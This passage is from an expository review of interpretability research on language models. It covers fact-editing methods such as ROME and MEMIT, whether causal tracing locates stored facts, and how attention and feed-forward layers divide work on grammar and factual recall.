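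Newer editors withstand more edits but have the same weakness. AlphaEdit, for example, confines its changes to directions that existing keys hardly use, and accounts for earlier edits. On medical facts, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that it kept moderate accuracy after 100 sequential edits, while MEMIT declined quickly. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. After 2,000 sequential edits, both had failed and the model had lost much of its general language ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

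Liu and colleagues trace the difference to how far the weights can drift. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Taking earlier edits into account slows this to logarithmic growth. They also derived a sequential update for which the bound stays constant. It gives the same weights after each edit, apart from rounding errors, as making all the edits so far in a single batch. These are worst-case bounds, but they match the order in which the methods fail.

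Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the damage to the gradual disruption of a few dominant directions in the model's weight matrices, on which its general abilities depend heavily. Their fix protects those directions, and they tested it on up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the damage to directions in which the model's signals are normally weak, where even a small edit is large by comparison.

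Editing the same subject several times is a special problem because the edits all use nearly the same key. A second edit to a fact about the Space Needle replaces the output from the first, so the first edit survives only if the new value happens to preserve it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method called RoSE for this case. On Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE's overall score was 67.3% after 20 edits in a row and 59.2% after 40.

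In the capacity studies, thousands of associations share the same weights. The damage fits that kind of overlapping storage much better than it fits a table with a separate entry for each fact, where rewriting one landmark's entry, however often, would leave the others unchanged.

### Do the consequences follow?

An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris should also change its country to France. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested whether edits to GPT-J carried over to questions that used another name for the subject, reversed the relation, or required one more step of reasoning. One edit changed the university attended by the engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then output Ann Arbor instead of Dublin as the city where Humphrey lived as a student.

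| Method | Another name (%) | Reversed relation (%) | One step further (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37 | 46 | 51 |
| MEMIT | 28 | 48 | 53 |
| New fact in the prompt | 89 | 93 | 55 |

The method in the last row changes no weights. It puts the new fact in the prompt, along with some demonstrations, and does much better on other names and reversed relations. ROME's design makes reversed relations hard, since an edit to the Space Needle's key does nothing for a prompt that begins with Paris. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits.

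Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a larger test called RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The test then checks whether the model

- draws logical conclusions, such as that Prince is Carminowe's sibling;
- combines the new fact with what it knows about Carminowe, such as his profession;
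- combines it with facts that lead to Prince, such as who founded Paisley Park Records;
- applies it to the name Prince Roger Nelson;
- remembers that Tyka Nelson is also Prince's sibling;
- leaves other facts, such as Prince's mother, alone.

They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model could already recall the relevant facts. Even so, average scores for the methods that edit weights ranged from 38% to 66%. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 27% on logical conclusions and 38% on each of the two kinds of combination. It also preserved only 38% of the tested facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

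That last figure is the kind of damage one would expect if the same key is used for every question about a subject. Yao, Wang and colleagues found less damage from ROME in GPT-J, where 79% of answers about the subject's other attributes stayed the same. They counted any unchanged answer, right or wrong, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also disagree about alternative names, on which every method in RippleEdits scored at least 87%. Cohen and colleagues tested only names for which the model had given the original answer before the edit, so they probably left out many that it couldn't link to the subject.

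Edits carried over worst to their logical conclusions when the subject was well known. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of these conclusions right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. A model has learned more facts about a popular subject, so more has to change. When an edit failed to carry over, the model usually didn't repeat its old answer. In 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

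Results for local edits haven't improved much. Of the ten editors in *Knowledge Updating?*, only one had any portability when edits were made in sequence, and it scored about 10. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical conclusions the hardest kind of consequence and uses logical rules to work out which further facts to edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) replaces local rewriting with training on stories that contain the new fact, together with questions that need several steps of reasoning. Over five successive batches of edits, this method kept higher portability than the methods it was compared with, and performance on earlier edits declined only modestly.

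The portability tests rule out the possibility that ROME changes a single record that the model uses whenever the Space Needle's location matters. They don't establish that ROME leaves the original fact in place and only overrides it. The model may have memorised "the Space Needle is in the United States" separately, directly from text, without ever deriving it from "Seattle". In that case, even a perfect rewrite of the city would leave the country unchanged.

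### Tracing hardly predicts where editing works

Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest tracing effects on average were also good layers to edit on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether this holds for individual facts. For example, if tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, they wanted to know whether layer 5 is the better place to edit the first and layer 17 the better place to edit the second.

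They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as early as layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20 (counting from one). They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

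If "Paris" goes from 0.01 to 0.95, the score is about 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all the layers together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

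ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes mostly from edits failing at the last layer. But tracing's small contribution doesn't depend on these high scores. With constrained fine-tuning of one layer, adding tracing raised the explained variation only from 75.6% to 75.8%. For ROME's success on rewordings, which is harder to predict, it rose from 27.9% to 30.3%.

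Hase and colleagues found the same result in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. Because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, they also looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points.

Inserting a falsehood might have been the wrong task, so they next tried editing tasks that more closely resembled tracing. They compared five tasks and four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. For each task, the table shows the largest increase in explained variation that tracing gave with any method.

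| Task | Aim for "The Space Needle is in the city of" | Largest gain from tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Paris" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Seattle" although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

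Tracing helps most with fact forcing, which uses almost the same set-up as tracing and has little practical use. Its failure with erasure counts more against the idea that facts are stored locally, because if a layer holds the link to Seattle, it ought to be the best place to remove that link.

### Different questions, or a noisy measurement?

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds where the model's internal states carry information about the answer as it processes a prompt, whereas editing tests where changing the weights best alters the answer. They sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute.

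An edit can plausibly change a model's answer without changing the weights that store the fact, because every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream. Suppose that the layers around layer 15 together raise the score of "Seattle" by 4. If an edit to layer 5 raises the score of "Paris" by 10, "Paris" will outscore "Seattle", although the weights that produce "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues still find the idea surprising, because swapping a Transformer's layers usually does great harm, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

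Under this defence, tracing still describes information flow, but a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found, because the two methods address different questions. Meng and colleagues had used editing as that confirmation. Tracing did help identify which *token* to edit, since editing works best on average at the subject's last token. Hase and colleagues accept this, but note that nobody had checked it fact by fact.

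Part of the mismatch may also arise because tracing can point to different layers when the same fact is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower to layers 16, 12 and 20 under three wordings. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but if the layer depends on the wording, it can't be a good guide to editing a fact that should hold under every wording.

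Tracing and editing results can still agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the two across the layers of two models that write by filling in masked tokens. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because Dream's edits kept working well in later layers, where the tracing effect had faded. Someone who studied only LLaDA would have concluded that tracing finds the right layers to edit.

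*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. Its method selects individual neurons to edit, rather than a layer chosen by causal tracing. The paper reports better reliability, portability and locality than earlier editors of this type, but somewhat lower fluency, so finer localisation may help with editing. However, changing fewer weights could reduce side effects wherever the fact is stored, so better locality doesn't show that the edited neurons stored it.

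### When edits succeed at random sites

A fair test of a location compares the best possible edit there with the best possible edits at other locations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran this test for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent whether an answer is true, and had made the model more truthful by shifting those heads' outputs.

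The same kind of shift worked far better at the 16 chosen attention heads than at 16 random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect. This initially supported the localisation. Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with an optimised one, trained to favour true answers but restricted to the heads being tested. With the optimised shift, both the chosen heads and the random ones did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers.

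They then edited one attention head at a time. Editing any one of five heads, out of 24 picked at random, could make the model as truthful as the full fine-tuning did, and none of the five had scored well with the probe. If several unrelated heads control truthfulness equally well, it can't be located in one particular head. The heads selected with the probe kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have something to do with truth, but they aren't needed to control what the model writes.

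This experiment concerned attention heads and a general tendency, not feed-forward layers and single facts, but the same reasoning applies to ROME because it also optimises. Its second step searches for an output at "Needle" that makes the rest of the model predict "Paris", and it would run the same search at any layer. A good search can succeed even at a layer that had nothing to do with the original answer. ROME scores above 96% at nearly every layer of GPT-J, as one would expect if most layers offer enough control.

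MEMIT shows the same thing on a larger scale. It wrote 10,000 false statements into six layers of GPT-J. The model can't have learned these statements there in training, so the edits show that those layers can store facts, but not what they stored before.

A successful edit therefore shows that a site can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there. To show that, equally well-optimised edits at other sites would have to fail, or removing the supposed store would have to remove the fact while similar changes elsewhere did not. Hase and colleagues came closest to running these comparisons, and the traced layers did not stand out for either inserting or erasing facts.

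## Is grammar handled by attention and fact by feed-forward layers?

Some evidence blurs the division that the two findings suggest, with grammar in attention heads and facts in feed-forward layers. Pythia-1b's agreement circuit has feed-forward neurons both before and after its attention head, and the weights of some attention heads in GPT-2 XL map "iPod" to "Apple". The division also partly reflects where researchers looked. The 2019 studies searched attention for grammar, and the first work on knowledge neurons searched feed-forward layers for facts, so they could not have found grammar in feed-forward layers or facts in attention heads. One remedy is to search for grammar with a method that finds facts in feed-forward layers.

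### Knowledge neurons for "these" and "those"

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues ran Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons on BLiMP sentences in which a determiner has to match its noun, such as "Carl cures those horses". BERT has to fill in the determiner, and each neuron's score estimates how much it contributes to the probability of the correct determiner. They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs in 1,000 different sentences and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of those sentences.

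The search returned neuron 9-1094 (neuron 1094 in layer 9, counting from zero) for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It returned neuron 10-2096 for about 85% of the combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with "these" or "those". The researchers left out a third neuron, 11-1835, which came up for about 90% of the singular combinations, because it also scored strongly for 3% of the combinations with "these".

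They then set the plural neuron to zero. Every plural modifier they tested became less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", and most singular ones became more likely. Among the four words used in the search, "this" became about four times as likely and "that" about three times, while "these" and "those" fell to less than half their earlier probability. Setting the singular neuron to zero had the opposite, weaker effect.

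Yet BERT still picked the right determiner in 94.8% of pairs after the edit, down from 100% before it. In three similar sets of sentences, accuracy dropped by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Probabilities can change a lot in relative terms without changing which word is more likely. For example, if "those" fell from 0.10 to 0.04 and "that" rose from 0.001 to 0.003, "those" would still be much more likely. Editing knowledge neurons for facts also often failed to change the answer, which changed in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

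The plural neuron doesn't match the grammatical rule exactly, either. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). "Scattered" does occur more often with plural nouns, so Niu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

### Is grammar as localised as fact?

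To compare grammar with facts, the researchers measured how similar the neuron scores are from one prompt to the next. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, stacked the $n$ lists in a matrix, and took its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

This is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are all at right angles to each other. The table gives the range across several sets of determiner sentences and across the relations in a collection of facts.

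| Model | Determiner and noun | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT, the scores for determiners fall well within the range for facts, and the neurons for both are mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both. In GPT-2, however, every set of determiner sentences scored below every factual relation. GPT-2 reads left to right and has to predict the noun from the determiner, so the answer varies more, which may explain some of the gap.

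The search may also not find anything specific to grammar or to facts. In GPT-2, four of the neurons it returned for "himself" and for singular verbs are also among the eight that Balogh lists as scoring highly for nearly every one of 20 factual prompts. All four are in the last layer. The prompts have answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", so a neuron that scores highly for all of them probably affects a wide range of predictions. Some of the resemblance between grammar and fact could therefore come from the search itself.

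In causal tracing of GPT-2 XL, the average trace for facts has an early peak for feed-forward layers and a late one for attention. When Niu and colleagues traced agreement instead, this pattern largely disappeared. For verbs, the feed-forward layers had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak near layer 25. That order resembles the circuit in Pythia-1b, where an attention head passes on the noun's number and neurons in later layers determine the verb. Many individual facts also lacked the two separate peaks, so the absence of this pattern doesn't distinguish grammar from fact.

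### If Canada's capital is Rome

The same study also tested ROME, the editor that rewrites one feed-forward matrix, for symmetry and synonymy. In the symmetry test, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The synonymy test checked whether the edit carried over to another word for the same thing. In each test, the new answer had to become more probable than the old one.

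| Edited statement | Follow-up | GPT-2 XL (%) | LLaMA-2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Rome | Rome is the capital of Canada, not Italy | 25 | 34 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Italy | The capital of Italy is Ottawa, not Rome | 24 | 33 |
| Anaxagoras works in the field of linguistics | Anaxagoras is a linguist, not a philosopher | 52 | 58 |

The edits succeeded on the edited statements themselves at least 96% of the time. In one example from the paper, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache after an edit, but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

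The first symmetry test is arguably unfair. The edit doesn't change Italy's capital, and editors are supposed to leave unrelated facts alone, so "Rome is the capital of Italy" is still a correct answer. The scores in the second row are just as low, and the objection doesn't apply there because Italy has only one capital, and if it is Ottawa, it can't also be Rome.

The researchers also used ROME to edit grammar, making GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The error carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to "The pilots near the taxi drivers". So the edit changed the verb that follows "the authors", not the general agreement rule. Edits to facts are tied to one subject in much the same way.

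### Knowledge, or patterns of words?

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns often make sense to a linguist, but they don't correspond to categories of grammar or fact. On this view, describing the layers as a key-value memory is too simple, and an explanation of recall has to include attention and the whole computation that produces the answer.

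Whether that follows depends on what counts as knowledge, and philosophers don't agree on a definition. Under a demanding one, someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada also knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa and can restate the fact in other words. ROME's edits clearly fail that standard. But a factual association is only a link from a subject and a relation to an answer, and it can exist in one direction. A printed phone book stores phone numbers even though looking up a name by number is impractical. The failed tests are good evidence against knowledge in the demanding sense, but they provide little evidence about whether feed-forward weights hold one-way associations.

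They also concern only associations that ROME wrote into the model. An association the model learned from many different sentences might be better connected to its converse and synonyms.

"Knowledge" covers several abilities. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* points out that completing "The capital of France is" requires the concepts France and Paris, the relation between them, and an understanding of how the prompt works, including its language. A neuron could contribute to the answer through any of these. The neurons in BERT that track grammatical number, for example, would presumably help give many factual answers the right form without storing any of their content.

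### Sixty-five per cent feed-forward

*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* measured how much feed-forward layers and attention each contribute to grammatical work. Feed-forward layers accounted for 65% of the effect and attention for 35%. The researchers built a dataset of ten grammatical transformations, such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher" or "She can swim" into "Can she swim?". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on it by training added weights equal to 0.52% of the model's parameters. The model produced exactly the right sentence 96.4% of the time.

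The researchers calculated the shares by zeroing attention heads and whole feed-forward layers one at a time and adding up how much each lowered the probability of the token that marks the transformation. About 38% of the total drop came from the last third of the network. When they projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary, the right token had almost no probability before layer 20.

The drops can't safely be added up, so the 65% is not strong evidence against assigning grammar to attention and fact to feed-forward layers. Redundant attention heads can compensate for one another, which makes attention's share look smaller than it is. The sum can also count the same loss twice. If the output needs both an attention head and a feed-forward layer, and removing either one lowers the token's probability by 0.6, the drops sum to 1.2, although a probability can't exceed 1.

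The units are also unequal, because zeroing one of the 32 attention heads in a layer is a much smaller intervention than zeroing all of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that zeroing is harsh because activations are rarely zero in normal use. The figure is even less impressive relative to size, because feed-forward layers hold 81% of the parameters in each layer of this model and attention contributed more per parameter.

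*Look Before You Leap* (2026) ablated a stretch of layers and measured how much more this affected factual tokens than function words. The difference was 9.9 for the feed-forward layers, 7.1 for attention, and 9.8 for both together, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict about 17. Ablating either kind of layer can evidently disrupt most of the same recall, so assigning a percentage of it to each has no clear meaning.

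Despite these problems, the transformation study makes it hard to argue that feed-forward layers play no part in grammar. But it covers only one fine-tuned model, in English, on a task that ordinary text rarely requires. The researchers add that each transformation may combine several smaller operations performed by different components.

Different parts of grammar may also rely on different components. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately in seven models and found that agreement mainly involved feed-forward units. Attention units mattered more for phenomena such as the link between "what" and its gap in "I know what she cooked". The studies of knowledge neurons and circuits have mostly examined agreement, so they might make grammar as a whole look more dependent on feed-forward layers than it is.

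### Separate circuits for grammar and fact?

A model could use different components for grammar and fact without using attention for one and feed-forward layers for the other. Hanna and colleagues tested this on five language models and ten tasks. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as agreement, and five concerned its use, including reasoning and world knowledge. For each task, they looked for a circuit, made up of both attention heads and feed-forward layers, that could still do the task when they replaced all activations outside it with those from a misleading prompt.

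Circuits for form shared little with circuits for use, but circuits for form also shared little with each other. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the models separate form from use. At least by this measure, these models have no single grammar region.

The researchers got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use, and the reverse was true of circuits for use. Two circuits can apparently do similar work through mostly different connections. So there is some evidence that models handle grammar separately from fact and reasoning, but the separation is between groups of circuits, not between attention and feed-forward layers.

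### Freezing one part during training

All of these experiments examine models that have already been trained. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, instead trained a small Llama-style model with some parts frozen at their random starting values. They froze the feed-forward layers in one version and the query and key matrices in another. In a third, called MixiT, they replaced the attention weights with a fixed random table, so each position mixes in the others in the same proportions regardless of the text.

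Two of the tasks need information from the context. In retrieval, the model reads up to 30 random pairs and then must give the partner of one item. The other task chains such lookups. In "adcada", the last letter is "a", the previous "a" was followed by "d", and the "d" before that one was followed by "c", so the answer after two steps is "c". A third task tests pure memorisation of 262,144 random associations that stay the same throughout training.

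| Part left random | Retrieval (%) | Chained steps (%) | Memorisation (%) | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward layers | 100 | 99.89 | 19 | 1.13 |
| Queries and keys | 97 | 96.73 | 69 | 2.25 |
| Attention weights (MixiT) | 11 | 48.58 | 67 | 2.18 |

The second and last rows contrast clearly. Without trained feed-forward layers, the model retrieves information from its context perfectly but memorises poorly. With fixed attention weights, it memorises fairly well but retrieves almost nothing from its context.

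The third row is more surprising, because random queries and keys barely hurt retrieval even though queries and keys determine where a head attends. Training can still redirect attention by changing the residual stream, as in Ravishankar and colleagues' experiments with frozen matrices. On Wikipedia text, the version with random queries and keys has a perplexity of roughly 22, which is reasonably close to the standard model's 16, while MixiT's is about 42.

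Memorisation turns out to depend on attention too. Dong and colleagues note that the standard model stores more than its few extra parameters would explain. Freezing the queries and keys fixes about 66,000 parameters and costs 31 points of accuracy, while freezing the feed-forward layers fixes about 396,000 and costs 81. For each frozen parameter, the queries and keys therefore cost more than twice as much accuracy. (The standard model reached 100%, so it may have had room to spare, and both losses could be underestimates.)

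Part of attention's role is to combine the pieces of a question. The model has only 790,400 parameters, far too few to give each of the 262,144 questions its own embedding, so each question must span several tokens, as "Space Needle" does. But a random mixture combines the pieces well enough for 67%. It is unclear what learned attention adds beyond that, though it may arrange the pieces so that the feed-forward layers can tell similar questions apart.

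These models are small, the tasks are mostly artificial, and none tests grammar. The results support a division between using the context and remembering associations. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, reach much the same conclusion from models trained on synthetic text. Feed-forward layers tended to learn which token usually follows another, while attention focused on information in the context. They identify noise in the gradients during training as a key cause, and they found similar differences when they ablated parts of Pythia models on simple reasoning tasks.

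*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* bypassed attention in selected layers, left the feed-forward layers intact, and concluded that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. This seems to contradict the view that feed-forward layers store facts, but a model reciting a passage needs attention to keep track of which passage it is and how far it has got. Bypassing attention could therefore stop the recitation even if the attention weights don't store the passage.

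### Moving and transforming

A narrower division might still hold, in which attention moves information between positions and feed-forward layers transform it at each position, whatever the information is about. The first part follows from the architecture, since only attention can move information between positions. Experiments have to settle whether attention also transforms information.

Several results fit a division in which attention moves information between positions and feed-forward layers process it. They include the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, BERT's number neurons, and factual recall, which usually runs from feed-forward layers at the subject to attention at the end of the prompt. For BERT to choose "those" before "horses", attention has to carry the noun's number to the determiner's position before a neuron there can act on it. The division also explains why researchers keep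 finding both attention and feed-forward layers at work in grammar and in recall, since both tasks require bringing in information from elsewhere in the text and processing it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect feed-forward layers to do much of the transforming. For fixed attention weights, an attention head applies the same matrix to every token vector it reads, so its output for a sum of two signals is the sum of its outputs for each. A feed-forward neuron can respond only when both signals are present. Let $s$ be 1 if the token's vector carries a signal for "Space" and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ do the same for "Needle". A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + n - 1)$ outputs 0 for either word alone and 1 for both, so it can recognise the Space Needle. The argument isn't conclusive, because the attention weights themselves depend nonlinearly on the text, and several attention layers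 can compute things that a single layer can't.

But multiplying by a matrix is already a transformation, and it can be a useful one. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads whose value and output matrices turn an item into the next one in its series, for example "first" into "second". The matrices are clearly biased toward counting up rather than down. Such a head typically reads the token at its own position, so it transforms information without moving it, which is the job that the narrower division assigns to feed-forward layers.

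It is less certain how common this arrangement is. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened attention heads in three models that can continue series of days, months and numbers. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two open models, the best candidate heads gave at least 78% of their attention to their own position. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% to the previous token and 7% to its own position. The screen measured attention weights, not what the heads write, so it may have missed the heads that do the counting in Pythia. A head that counts may also do other things, as the one in Pythia-1.4B had four distinct kinds of behaviour on ordinary text.

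Factual recall isn't confined to feed-forward layers either. Some attention heads link a subject directly to an answer, and models trained without any feed-forward layers can still store facts in their attention matrices. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the model with frozen feed-forward layers still learned 19% of the associations, about 50,000 of them, in its attention matrices and embeddings. Attention can therefore handle both grammar and facts, while feed-forward layers can handle only facts.
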